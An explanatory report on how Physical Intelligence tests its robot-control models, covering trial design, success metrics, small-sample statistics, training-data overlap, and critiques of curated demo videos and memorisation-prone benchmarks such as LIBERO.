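# How Physical Intelligence tests its robot models, and the criticism of curated robot demo videos

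## How robot models are tested and what a video can show

Physical Intelligence is a San Francisco company that develops general-purpose models for controlling robots but doesn't build the robots themselves. Researchers from Google DeepMind, Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley founded it in February 2024 with the entrepreneur Lachy Groom and Adnan Esmail of the defence company Anduril. Its stated aim is "a model that will control any robot to do any task". Its first model, π0 (pronounced "pi-zero"), came out on 31 October 2024, and π0.5 followed on 22 April 2025. On 17 November 2025 the company presented π0.6 and π*0.6, a version that also learned from its own practice, and it released π0.7 on 16 April 2026. Dina (2026) reported in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* that in late October 2026 the company had no revenue and was in talks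 to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion. To show the public what its models can do, the company relies mainly on scores from its own tests and on edited videos of robots at work.

### From camera image to movement

All of these are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the breakthrough to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. RT-2 was a language model that could also read images, and Google had trained it to output robot actions directly.

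A VLA works in a loop. It receives the current camera images and an instruction such as "fold the towel", and returns a short run of motor commands. The robot carries them out, the cameras take new pictures, and the loop starts again. Physical Intelligence's *π0* (2024) describes how the company built its first VLA. The company started with a 3-billion-parameter model already trained on text and images from the web. Such a model produces words, one discrete piece at a time, but a robot arm needs smooth commands up to 50 times a second. So the company added a part that generates movements by flow matching, a technique that refines random numbers into a usable movement in a few steps. The model then trained on demonstrations, which are recordings of a person operating a robot, usually by remote control (teleoperation). More training on one task or one robot is called fine-tuning. Any trained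 model that turns images and an instruction into movement is called a policy.

Robot policies typically fail when small errors compound. For example, the gripper closes slightly off target and leaves the cup at an angle that appeared in no demonstration, which makes the policy's next movement worse. Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 announcement (2025) says that it is not hard to get a robot to succeed half of the time, but very hard to get it to succeed every time. Buyers and researchers therefore want to know how often a policy succeeds, which a single success cannot show.

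### How a trial runs

A real-robot test consists of trials. Before each one, a person puts each object in its place and the arms in their rest position. The operator gives the instruction and starts the policy. The trial ends when the robot finishes the task, gets stuck and can't recover, or reaches the time limit. Someone then scores the trial, resets the scene and starts the next one. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) notes that an evaluator usually has to stay for the whole session to supervise, reset and score. The team built a system that does most of this without a person, but such systems are still unusual. *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) surveys the established real-robot benchmarks and finds that most of them still depend on people to set the scene or judge the outcome.

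Scoring a robot's attempt can be hard because observers may disagree about what counts as success. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which three of the researchers watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The ice went in, but the robot then hesitated and tipped the cup over while setting it down on the table. Two of the researchers called this a failure and the third called it a success. The paper recommends writing detailed success criteria beforehand and having someone other than the person who wrote them do the scoring.

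Comparing two policies fairly takes even more care. The Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, ran every policy from the same starting state, in random order, before moving to the next, and the evaluator did not know which policy was running. To restore the scene, the evaluator laid a stored picture over the live camera image and moved the objects until the two matched. The team also warns against reading much into an absolute success rate, because the testers set the difficulty. Scattering the objects more widely lowers the rate, and collecting more demonstrations of the task raises it.

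Reports of such tests often use three measures. The success rate is the share of trials in which the policy completes the whole task. Task progress is the average share of a task's scored steps that the policy completes, so partial completion counts. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour.

Task progress, success rate and throughput can rank the same policies differently, as a hypothetical example shows. A robot has three minutes to pack a lunch box in five steps: open the lid, put in a sandwich, put in an apple, put in a napkin, and close the lid. In ten trials, policy A completes the first four steps every time but closes the lid only once. Its task progress is 82% (nine trials at 80% and one at 100%), but its success rate is 10%. Policy B packs the box perfectly in five trials and never moves in the other five, so it scores 50% on both measures. If every trial lasts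 the full three minutes and reset time is excluded, A's throughput is 2 boxes an hour and B's is 10. A faster policy that takes one minute per trial would pack 24 boxes an hour, even if it succeeded in only four trials out of ten.

This happens with real robots too. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a policy that had to pick up two spatulas, flip a pancake and serve it on a plate. It flipped the pancake in all 23 trials but completed the whole task in only 4. Partial credit helps engineers see where a policy fails, but a reader who mistakes a progress score for a success rate will badly overrate a policy like this one.

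### Why the tests are small and hard to repeat

The main burden of testing is people's time. Evaluating OpenVLA, a VLA with open weights (parameters that anyone can download and run), took more than 2,500 trials at three institutions and over 100 hours of labour, according to Zhou and colleagues. Few groups test that much. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on robots with multi-fingered hands, a field related to VLAs, most of which control simple grippers. Of the 89 papers with a real-robot experiment, 19 don't report the number of trials. Among the 39 that give a count for each task or condition, the median is 15 trials and the most common number is 10.

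Repeating a test is difficult even for the people who ran it. Motors wear and heat up: when Zhou and colleagues ran one policy through 450 trials in about eleven hours, its scores began to sink after roughly eight, which they put down to overheating in a cheap arm. Lighting and camera position matter because the policy acts on what the cameras deliver, and a shift that a person would hardly notice can ruin it. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After a reorganisation of the lab they ran it again from the same starting states and got 0 out of 8. (If nothing relevant had changed, chance would produce a split that lopsided about once in 500 times.)

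Object placement alone can decide which policy looks better. In the same shirt-folding study, two policies had similar overall success rates, 72% and 80%. Both always succeeded from three of the five starting positions and mostly failed from a fourth. A tester who happened to give one policy more of the easy positions would have declared it the winner. Testers can also skew results without meaning to, because people who record demonstrations learn to arrange a scene so that the robot succeeds. Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore recommend keeping them out of the evaluation.

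### What a handful of trials can tell

Suppose a policy succeeds in 8 trials out of 10. Its underlying success rate, the one that would emerge over thousands of trials, need not be 80%. The Wilson interval gives a range of rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For an observed rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ trials, its two ends are

$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\left(\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right)$$

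with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. With $n = 10$ and $\hat{p} = 0.8$ this comes to $(0.992 \pm 0.314)/1.384$, or about 49% to 94%. The policy might fail every other time, or hardly ever. More trials at the same observed rate narrow the range, but slowly:

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 20 of 25 | 80% | 61% to 91% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
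| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

Telling two policies apart is harder than measuring one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calculates that a test needs about 356 trials per policy to detect the difference between true success rates of 60% and 70% four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level. Abuelsamen points out that with 20 trials each, even a 20-point gap is not statistically significant. The Toyota team ran 50 trials per task for each policy and condition, far more than is usual, and still warned of a significant risk that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

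Pooling trials across tasks makes the average success rate more precise. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, gives each policy ten trials per task, so it reports totals over all its tasks and recommends at least 100 trials for comparing policies on a single task. An average over twenty tasks with ten trials each rests on 200 trials, but the success rate on any one task remains almost as uncertain as before. The formulas also assume independent trials. Trials that use the same operator and table on the same afternoon are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is usually larger than the calculated interval.

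All of this assumes that the testers count every trial. A demo video is published footage of a robot at work that its makers have chosen and edited, and it typically shows the trials that went well. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one good take in $N$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^N$. In twenty attempts, that chance is 88% for a policy that succeeds 10% of the time and 64% for one that succeeds 5% of the time. So one clean run shows that the robot can do the task at least once, but is compatible with almost any success rate.

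An unbroken series is much better evidence. A policy with success rate $p$ succeeds ten times in a row with probability $p^{10}$, which is below 5% when $p$ is under 74%. Ten straight successes therefore support a success rate of at least 74% (a one-sided 95% bound), but only if no attempt was left out. A policy that succeeds 70% of the time has a 58% chance of producing ten successes in a row somewhere in a session of 100 trials, and an editor could make a video with no failures by showing only that stretch.

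### What a viewer needs to know

Five questions cover most of what separates a demo video from a test result.

- Did the policy control the robot throughout? A teleoperated robot can look exactly like an autonomous one on film. There are also cases in between. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) includes one video in which a person talks the robot through using an air fryer step by step, and another in which the system generates those steps itself. The captions tell them apart, and without captions a viewer could not.

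- At what speed does the video play? At double speed a three-minute task takes ninety seconds and the robot's hesitations all but vanish, so the viewer gets the wrong idea of its throughput. A label is enough to fix this. In Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), a wheel loader in Utah carries the label "2x" and a two-armed robot in San Francisco "1x".

- Are there cuts? A cut can remove a dropped object, a reset or a helping hand. The company's caption to a π0 laundry video says that the footage is uncut and that a single policy ran fully autonomously, which rules out splicing together the best moments of several specialised policies.

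- Was the scene in the training data? A policy that trained on demonstrations from this very table, with these very shirts, faces a far easier job than one working zero-shot, with no training data for that task, place or robot. When the Toyota team changed the objects or moved to a different robot station, success rates fell on most tasks. It matters too whether the policy is a generalist or had fine-tuning for the one task on show.

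- How many attempts did the makers record, and how did they pick this one? The footage itself holds no trace of the answer. A long uncut recording of trial after trial goes some way, since any failures in that stretch stay in view, but the makers still choose where it begins and ends. For the rest a viewer depends on them to publish the count.

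## How Physical Intelligence tests and presents its models

Physical Intelligence tests its models on real robots that do household chores and light industrial work. Its papers are much more informative than its videos because they include scoring rules, descriptions of failures and ablations. In an ablation, the company trains a copy of the model without one ingredient and repeats the test to see whether that ingredient mattered. Some tasks recur from paper to paper. In the oldest of these, from the 2024 π0 paper, the robot takes a T-shirt or a pair of shorts from a basket, flattens it, folds it and puts it on a stack.

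### Chores in unfamiliar homes

In *π0.5* (2025), the company tested whether a robot could tidy rooms that were not in its training data. It used the kitchens and bedrooms of three real homes, but made most of its comparisons between models in three mock kitchens and three mock bedrooms. The robot had to put dishes in a sink, put an item in a drawer, put clothes in a laundry basket or make a bed. All four chores were in the training data, so only the rooms and objects were new.

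This paper documents its testing procedure better than the company's other recent papers. Each policy got ten trials per task, or 40 in a standard comparison. The testers alternated between policies, so that a change in the light or the hardware would affect all of them, and checked the differences for statistical significance. One experiment tested whether the robot follows instructions. The robot faced five objects and had to move the one named in the instruction, which always lay further away than the others, so a policy that ignored the instruction would pick correctly only about one time in five. The company also reported that leaving out web data made no significant difference on the four chores, although it did reduce performance when the robot had to pick out unfamiliar kinds of object.

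The scores for the chores measure task progress, not success rates. In the dishes task, the robot gets a point for each of four dishes it picks up and another for each one it places in the sink. A robot scores 50% if it puts two dishes in the sink and ignores the rest, or if it picks up all four and drops them on the floor.

The procedure has weaknesses. The appendix on scoring doesn't mention blinding, so the scorers may have known which policy they were watching. The company also excluded trials that its staff had cancelled because of "robot failures, time limitations or other causes", and it doesn't report how many. Excluding a trial because a motor broke is reasonable, but the wording could also cover trials cancelled because the policy took too long, and excluding those would make the policy look better than it is.

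The central result in *π0.5* is that average performance generally rose with the number of locations in the training data. With 104 locations, the model did about as well as a control model trained on data from the test rooms, so working in an unfamiliar room seems to have hurt its performance little. The paper also describes failures: the robot could not open drawers with unfamiliar handles, its arm blocked the camera's view of a spill, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away.

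### Speed and reliability after practice

π*0.6 learns from practice as well as from demonstrations. The robot attempts a task, a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct a mistake. A second model learns from these records to predict how far the robot is from finishing. The policy then trains on all the attempts, with a label that tells it which movements brought the robot closer to success than expected.

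Physical Intelligence set strict conditions for success in the main tests:

| Task | What counts as success | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | One item folded and stacked in the right place | 200 seconds |
| Diverse laundry | A button-up shirt folded and stacked | 500 seconds |
| Double espresso | Every step from grinding to serving, without a critical mistake such as a spill | 200 seconds |
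| Box assembly | A flat cardboard sheet turned into a finished, stacked box | 600 seconds |

The policy in the second row trained on eleven kinds of laundry, and the company tested it on one of the hardest, which made a high score harder to achieve. Human raters judged each trial on several aspects of quality, and the company combined their ratings into a verdict of success or failure.

Practice more than doubled throughput on the button-up shirt and the espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate on both. Success rates reached 90% or more on every task except the button-up shirt. The company fine-tuned a separate specialist policy for each task. In a narrower test, the robot had to fold one orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position that often made the earlier policy fail. After two rounds of 600 practice attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. This is good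 evidence that practice can remove a known fault, but little evidence of how the policy would do on other shirts.

The error bars in this paper's charts show the standard error, so they are about half as long as bars for a 95% confidence interval would be. The paper doesn't give the number of trials behind them. A reader could estimate it from the error bars, since a standard error of five points at a 90% success rate corresponds to about 36 independent trials, but shouldn't have to. The numbers that look like trial counts (300 T-shirt attempts per round, and 960 for boxes) describe the practice data.

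The company also ran the robots for long stretches. One made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. The paper doesn't report how many drinks the robot made or spoiled.

### One model without fine-tuning

Physical Intelligence tried to replace its specialist models with a single model, π0.7. The company reports that π0.7 performed about as well as the π*0.6 specialists on the espresso, laundry and box tasks, and had higher throughput on button-up shirts and boxes.

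One reason is that π0.7 learned from the specialists. Its training data include recordings of earlier models, both from practice and from evaluations. Each recording is labelled with its speed, its mistakes and its quality on a scale from 1 to 5. These labels let the model learn from a clumsy attempt without copying it, and at test time the operators ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. A copy trained without the evaluation recordings did worse, especially in throughput. π0.7 had learned from its predecessors' attempts at the espresso test, but for the tests of generalization, the company kept the models' own earlier runs on those tasks out of the training data.

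The broadest of those tests took place in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to the model. Each of the 14 scenarios had three to six instructions in sequence, such as tidying objects, opening furniture or wiping up a spill. π0.7 clearly beat π0.5 and π0.6. The score is the share of individual instructions that the robot followed, which is more lenient than the share of scenarios it completed. If a robot follows each instruction 90% of the time and the failures are independent, it completes a sequence of five only 59% of the time.

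Another test checked whether the model would follow an instruction that goes against its training data, in which robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. The testers asked for the reverse, with twelve objects to sort. Earlier models struggled, and π0.7 did much better.

### Folding a shirt on an unfamiliar robot

The company had collected its folding data mostly on small, light arms. It then had π0.7 fold T-shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, which are long, heavy industrial arms for which it had no laundry data at all. Physical Intelligence publishes the rubric, which has a maximum of six points:

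- one point for the first fold, if the robot grasps the cloth with both arms and the folded edge ends up within 5 inches of where it should be;
- one point for the second fold, by the same standard;
- one point for the last fold, which the right arm makes, again within 5 inches;
- up to three points for the quality of the finished shirt, which the scorer compares with a chart.

A robot succeeds only if it scores all six points, so it can make all three folds, score five points and still fail. The shirt starts flat on the table, so the robot doesn't have to pull it from a basket and spread it out.

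For comparison, the company recruited ten of its most experienced operators, who had spent an average of 375 hours controlling robots remotely. None had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms before, and they got no warm-up. Each made three attempts, with the same time limit and scoring as the policy. The operators reached 90.9% task progress and an 80.6% success rate. π0.7 reached 85.6% and 80%, using a second model that generates pictures of the next intermediate goal.

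This comparison is the most informative in the paper because it shows how hard the task is on that robot. However, it compares the policy with people operating an awkward machine by remote control, not with people folding shirts by hand. Thirty attempts also leave a wide margin of error.

The human success rate of 80.6% doesn't match any whole number of successes in 30 attempts, since 24 would be 80.0% and 25 would be 83.3%. The paper doesn't explain the figure. A table of raw counts would have cleared this up, though the discrepancy doesn't show whether the human or the policy folded better. Neither the text nor the captions give the policy's number of trials on this or any other task, so its 80% could be 8 out of 10 or 40 out of 50.

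### Seen and unseen tasks

The company's best-known example of a new skill is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which its robots had never collected data. According to Physical Intelligence, simply asking for such a long, unfamiliar task doesn't work, so a person coached the robot aloud through steps such as picking up the sweet potato and opening the air fryer. With coaching, π0.7 did far better than the earlier models. The company then used the recorded instructions to train a second policy to give the instructions instead, and the robot could do the task on its own about as well as it had with coaching. This required no new recordings of a person operating the arms, but the final system had still been trained for the task, using the coach's spoken instructions.

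The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that Physical Intelligence found two training episodes in which a robot closes an air fryer, along with footage from DROID, a public dataset of robot recordings. In the DROID footage, a robot arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside. The company calls these episodes "quite different" from its own test, but The Decoder considers them structurally very close to it and compares the problem to data contamination in language models, where test questions appear in the training text.

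Physical Intelligence concedes that it finds it hard to determine which tasks are truly "seen" or "unseen", because its dataset is so large and varied that a related skill may be present under another label or as part of another task. It says that recombining familiar skills is the ability it wants to build, and argues that the result for a user is much the same whether a behaviour is new or a "remixing" of old ones.

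That reply is convincing if the goal is only to cook a sweet potato, but less convincing as evidence that the robot will manage the next appliance, which may depend on whether the training data includes something similar. In an ablation the company ran, removing the most varied fifth of its robot data hurt performance on new short tasks much more than removing a random fifth. This shows that variety helps, but the varied fifth may also have contained the tasks most similar to the test tasks. A more direct test would be to remove every air fryer from the training data, retrain the model and repeat the task.

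Success rates often exceed 90% on tasks the company counts as seen, and fall to between 60% and 80% on tasks, or combinations of task and robot, that it counts as new.

### Comparisons with its own models

Most of the baselines in these papers are the company's own work. Physical Intelligence compared π0.5 with π0 and an improved π0, and π0.7 with π0.5, π0.6 and specialists derived from π0.6. The π0.5 tests also included a version in which OpenAI's GPT-4 chose the steps, and that version came last. For π*0.6, the company compared its training method with two established methods that it had adapted. None of the three papers includes a complete robot policy from another developer.

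Comparing a model with its predecessor is useful because, with the same robots and similar data, a difference in the score is likely to come from the change under study. But these tests would not reveal whether a model that beats all its predecessors still trails a competitor.

Comparing scores between papers is risky too, because the success criteria differ. In the π*0.6 tests, the robot had to finish and stack a box within 600 seconds. The π0.7 rubric requires only that the robot fold the box correctly and without major damage. The π0.7 paper also reports throughput on these tasks relative to the specialists, which shows that the new model is faster but not how many boxes it makes in an hour.

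### The Robot Olympics

In one case an outsider chose the tasks. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a list of challenges he wrote after being disappointed by a competition in which humanoid robots fought each other. Holson argued that people want robots that do chores, and that laundry folding suits current techniques so well that success at it doesn't show a robot can do other chores. The list had five categories, from doors to wet and greasy cleaning, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each.

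Three months later, Physical Intelligence published its attempt in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), with videos of a robot opening a self-closing door and going through it, using a key, turning a sock inside out and washing a greasy pan. The company had fine-tuned a model based on π0.6, using less than nine hours of data for most tasks. It awarded itself gold in three categories and silver in two.

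The same page states that the policies were "often not consistent", with an average success rate of 52% and average task progress of 72%. A medal therefore means only that the company demonstrated a solution, which the robot may not have been able to repeat reliably. The average also doesn't show how much success varied between tasks. Some may have worked nearly every time and others hardly ever. The baseline model, which had the usual training on images and text but none on large-scale robot data, completed no task and reached 9% progress. This is strong evidence that robot data helped, though a model without any such training is easy to outperform.

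Physical Intelligence disclosed where it departed from the rules. It used a stationary robot for some tasks that Holson had meant for mobile robots, and its robot picked the key up from a table instead of taking it from a person's hand. The gripper could not peel an orange, so the robot used a tool, and the company did not count that attempt. The company skipped the gold laundry task because the gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve.

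Scientific American interviewed Holson in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, and counted 11 of the 15 challenges as completed. Holson had expected the hardest to take a year or more and called the speed "wild". He now thinks home robots are at least six years away, down from an earlier estimate of at least fifteen. He called the results "incredibly impressive", but warned that the robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. Both the praise and the warning fit the results, since the robot could do many hard things but succeeded only about half the time. As an example of how long it can take to get from a lab video to a product, Holson pointed to Waymo, whose cars were driving on public roads in 2009 but did not give him a paid ride until 2024.

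### Robots at customers' sites

Commercial use tests a robot in places that the model's developer did not arrange. In *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026), two partners describe their own deployments. Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's pack online orders in warehouses across the United States. Both companies fine-tuned π0.5 and π0.6 and found the newer π0.6 better.

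Weave measures autonomy as the share of total time that the robot works without remote staff, who step in, for instance, to make a fold presentable. When the training data for π0.6 included Weave's recordings, missed grasps per laundry load fell by 42% and interventions by 50%. Ultra reports success rates and throughput with 95% confidence intervals. Its chart axes run from 125 to 175 items an hour for throughput and from 85% to 100% for success, so small differences look large.

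Ultra's most striking figure is 96.4% autonomy over a full shift. If this is a share of time, an eight-hour shift would include about 17 minutes of human help. That could be one long rescue or a hundred ten-second interventions, and the difference would matter to a warehouse manager. The figure also doesn't measure success, because a robot can work autonomously and still pack the wrong item. Ultra says its remote team steps in to keep orders correct, so the orders customers receive are the work of both the robot and the staff.

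Weave and Ultra's experience is valuable because they have first-hand knowledge and real orders to fill. But both companies sell robots that run on these models, and their account appeared on their supplier's website, so they are not neutral.

### How the company labels its videos

Both partner reports come with what Physical Intelligence calls a "continuous shot". One shows a robot folding laundry at a customer's site, and the other shows the whole packing shift. For π*0.6, the company provides time-lapse videos in which each task runs for several hours. These long recordings are the company's best footage, although a time-lapse can hide brief human help.

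The October 2026 page on the company's cloud service for developers has shorter clips from many partners. Captions to the featured clips give the location, playback speed and some background. Physical Intelligence writes that a robot that smooths the edges of small parts, made by the company Almond, runs a model that the team obtained after four days of work with the service. The caption for a wheel loader describes it as autonomous, with no operator "inside the machine", which does not rule out someone watching from elsewhere, ready to take over. The page also mentions that some partners had trouble with their network connections, which matters for a robot whose policy runs in a distant data centre.

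These labels show a clip's speed and location, and partly show who was in control. They don't give the number of takes or the success rate. For the Robot Olympics, the company published an average success rate in the text alongside the videos, which shows that the robot failed about as often as it succeeded.

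## The case against curated videos and in-house results

A genuine robot video can still mislead. In the Substack post *How to Fake a Robotics Result*, the roboticist Chris Paxton argues that most robot videos are real, but that a policy can easily overfit to one scene and a short clip hides its limits. An overfitted policy works in the scene it trained on and hardly anywhere else.

### Policies tuned to one scene

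Overfitting can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose a team records 200 demonstrations of a robot putting a bottle into a basket, always at the same table with the bottle on the left. The policy learns to reproduce the operator's movements from the camera images. Because the bottle hardly moves between recordings, the policy can do this by learning to reach left, close the gripper and swing right, without learning to find the bottle, and the training doesn't penalise this shortcut. The team then films the robot working smoothly at the same table, and viewers assume that it would find the bottle anywhere. If someone moved the bottle a hand's width to the right, the gripper might miss it.

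In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of failure in simulation. They removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, and the robot still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood. When they put a can of soup there, the robot grasped the soup. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters.

Having someone outside the team move the objects between attempts, or ask for a different object on the same table, would help show whether a policy has memorised a scene. A longer video wouldn't, because a policy that has memorised a scene can succeed there a hundred times in a row. Physical Intelligence's tests in unfamiliar homes address this problem directly, but its policy for folding a single orange T-shirt is more open to this objection.

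### Hidden remote control

The best-documented case of undisclosed teleoperation is Tesla's. On 10 October 2024, at an event near Los Angeles, prototypes of the company's humanoid robot, Optimus, poured drinks and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. Bloomberg's *Tesla Optimus Bots Were Remotely Operated at Cybercab Event* (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the robots walked on their own but that employees elsewhere oversaw many of the interactions. One of these people said Elon Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks earlier, which left too little time to prepare the software. Musk didn't mention the remote operators in his webcast remarks, and one investor later wrote that he had been "fooled". However, a video from the event appears to show an Optimus bartender telling a guest that it was being "assisted by a human".

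Understanding AI recounts that Musk told the crowd Optimus was "not a canned video". That was true, but people watching a live show can't tell who controls the robot any better than people watching an edited clip.

Some critics think such help is the norm. Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, says in *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* that most of the humanoids people see are teleoperated or limited to very specific paths and chores. Black (2026) writes in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* that behind the staged videos there is "usually a human with a remote control". Neither gives a count, so these are informed impressions. They are also about humanoids, and Matthieu, Black and Bloomberg don't make the claim about Physical Intelligence, which often states in its captions whether a robot ran autonomously.

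### Selected takes

Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, advises readers to ignore demo videos, because the makers may have picked the one success in 100 attempts, arranged the scene to suit the robot or edited the footage to flatter it. Newman adds that robotics has no equivalent of ChatGPT that people can try for themselves. This is a little too strong for Physical Intelligence, because anyone can download π0 and π0.5. But trying them on a real chore requires a robot, so most people still have to rely on the videos.

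A robot's shape can also mislead viewers. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told Ars Technica for *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that a dancing robot arm may just seem "cool", while a humanoid doing the same dance leads people to assume more about its abilities. This matters less for Physical Intelligence, since most of its videos show arms on a table or a wheeled base.

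Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, predicts that a lot of money will disappear in attempts to get any performance out of today's humanoids, and that people will then mostly forget these robots (Fortune, 2026). On his website, he writes that people expect a new research result to change everything, but that the technologies that reshaped the economy took more than 50 years of continuous use at scale. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts based on a video, but it has little bearing on whether a particular test was fair.

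MIT Technology Review discusses Physical Intelligence by name in its October 2026 report on humanoids. As summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), the report warns that demonstrations often obscure remote control or scripted movements, and that current systems are highly likely to fail at anything outside their training data. It also raises the same doubt as The Decoder about π0.7's air fryer test, that related training data may explain the result. This doubt is about how new the task was, not about whether the company hid failed takes or a remote operator.

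### Weak baselines and loose testing

Suppose a company fine-tunes a general model on 500 demonstrations of setting a table, and it succeeds in 80% of trials. If a small policy trained from scratch on the same demonstrations reaches 78%, the general model has added almost nothing. Without that comparison, readers can't tell which part of the system produced the result. A related objection is that Physical Intelligence's recent papers don't include a competitor's robot policy as a baseline.

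In 2024, Kress-Gazit and colleagues objected that robotics papers commonly report a success rate with little or no information about the number of trials, the starting conditions, the definition of success or the failures. They recommended blinded comparisons, statistical analysis and a description of how the robot failed.

They also recommend measuring how well the robot moves, because two successful trials can differ a great deal. In one of their tests, a robot arm pushed a bowl across a table. The same policy scored −2.72 for smoothness in one successful trial and −11.13 in another, on a scale where values closer to zero are better.

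The Toyota Research Institute put most of this advice into practice in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. The team trained general policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and compared them with single-task policies trained from scratch. It ran 1,800 blinded trials on real robots, enough for 36 combinations of policy, task and condition at 50 trials each. The tasks ranged from turning a mug the right way up to coring an apple. Someone making a demo video has an incentive to choose easy tasks, but the team made its tasks hard on purpose, aiming for a success rate of about 50%, because two policies that both nearly always succeed are difficult to tell apart.

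Toyota also checked its scorers by having a second group of people review about 27% of nearly 2,700 real-robot trials, including some from earlier rounds. The reviewers disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of the trials they reviewed, and with the answers to detailed questions about what the robot had done in 6.25% of cases. This suggests that a clear rubric can make human scoring quite reliable, at least within one organisation.

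The main finding is that fine-tuned general policies beat single-task ones across all tasks combined. Their advantage grew when conditions changed. Of 16 simulated tasks from the training data, they did significantly better on 3 under normal conditions and on 10 under altered ones. They also needed less data. When setting a breakfast table, a general policy fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations outperformed a single-task policy trained on all of them.

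Without fine-tuning, the general policy was significantly worse than the single-task policy in three of eight comparisons on real robots and indistinguishable from it in the other five. After the tests, the team found an error in how it had prepared the training data, which it says may have hurt the result. It also reports that, under one fine-tuned policy, the simulated robot never moved from its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts to turn a cup upside down. A publicity video would probably have left out this failure, though it matters to anyone thinking of using such a policy.

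The study supports Physical Intelligence's general approach, since training on many tasks helped. But it tested Toyota's models, so it doesn't verify Physical Intelligence's scores.

### What can be said for videos

A video can show that something is possible, which is valuable when experts doubt it. Benjie Holson, who set the Robot Olympics challenges, told Scientific American that he had expected it to be much longer before a robot could plausibly do something useful in a human space, "even as a demo". One success changed his forecast, but someone deciding whether to buy a robot would need more evidence.

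Another defence is that thorough testing takes too long. Physical Intelligence allows up to ten minutes for each attempt at assembling a box, so 50 attempts could take more than eight hours for a single policy, not counting the time to reset the scene. Testing five versions on ten such tasks could take over 400 hours. A small company can't do this for every new model. But this doesn't excuse leaving out the number of trials, since the company already has that figure and could publish it without further testing.

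The company could also point out that public benchmarks have their own faults. *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* (Pertsch, 2026) reported evidence that someone had manipulated RoboArena, which tests models on real robots. Simulated benchmarks are cheaper and easier to repeat, but LIBERO, the most widely used one for VLAs, has a serious flaw.

### How LIBERO rewards memorisation

In LIBERO, a simulated robot arm does household tasks such as putting groceries in a basket. The test tasks are the same as the training tasks, with the same instructions, objects and goals. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts that Zhou, Xu and colleagues call visually imperceptible. A policy can therefore get a nearly perfect score by memorising its training scenes.

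LIBERO-PRO keeps the robot and the basic tasks but makes larger changes, such as swapping the positions of two objects or asking for a different task in the same scene. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes seven kinds of change, including to the camera angle, the lighting and the arm's starting pose. Both teams tested Physical Intelligence's models. The table gives success rates for versions fine-tuned on LIBERO. The first two rows come from *ΔWAM* (2026), and the last two are averages of results listed in *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026).

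| Simulated test | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, unchanged | 94% | 97% |
| LIBERO-Plus, all seven kinds of change | 54% | 86% |
| LIBERO-PRO, positions of objects swapped | under 1% | 21% |
| LIBERO-PRO, different task in the same scene | 0% | 1% |

The two models score almost the same on the original benchmark. The altered tests show that π0.5 is much more robust, but it nearly always fails when asked to do something else in a familiar scene.

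Some of its high scores are misleading as well. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) lists a success rate of 95.8% for π0.5 when only the wording of the instruction changes. This doesn't show that the model understands the instruction, because the task stays the same and a policy that ignored the instruction would do just as well. Fei and colleagues tested this by giving another model, OpenVLA-OFT, no instruction at all. Its success rate hardly changed on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

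These results are the strongest evidence against Physical Intelligence's models in this debate, but they are narrow. The versions tested had been fine-tuned on a few dozen tasks in fixed scenes, which may have taught them to ignore the instruction. For the company's tests in real homes, π0.5 was trained on far more varied data, so the collapse on LIBERO-PRO doesn't contradict the home results. The collapse mainly matters for customers who fine-tune a model on demonstrations from a single workbench, since they could see the same failure.

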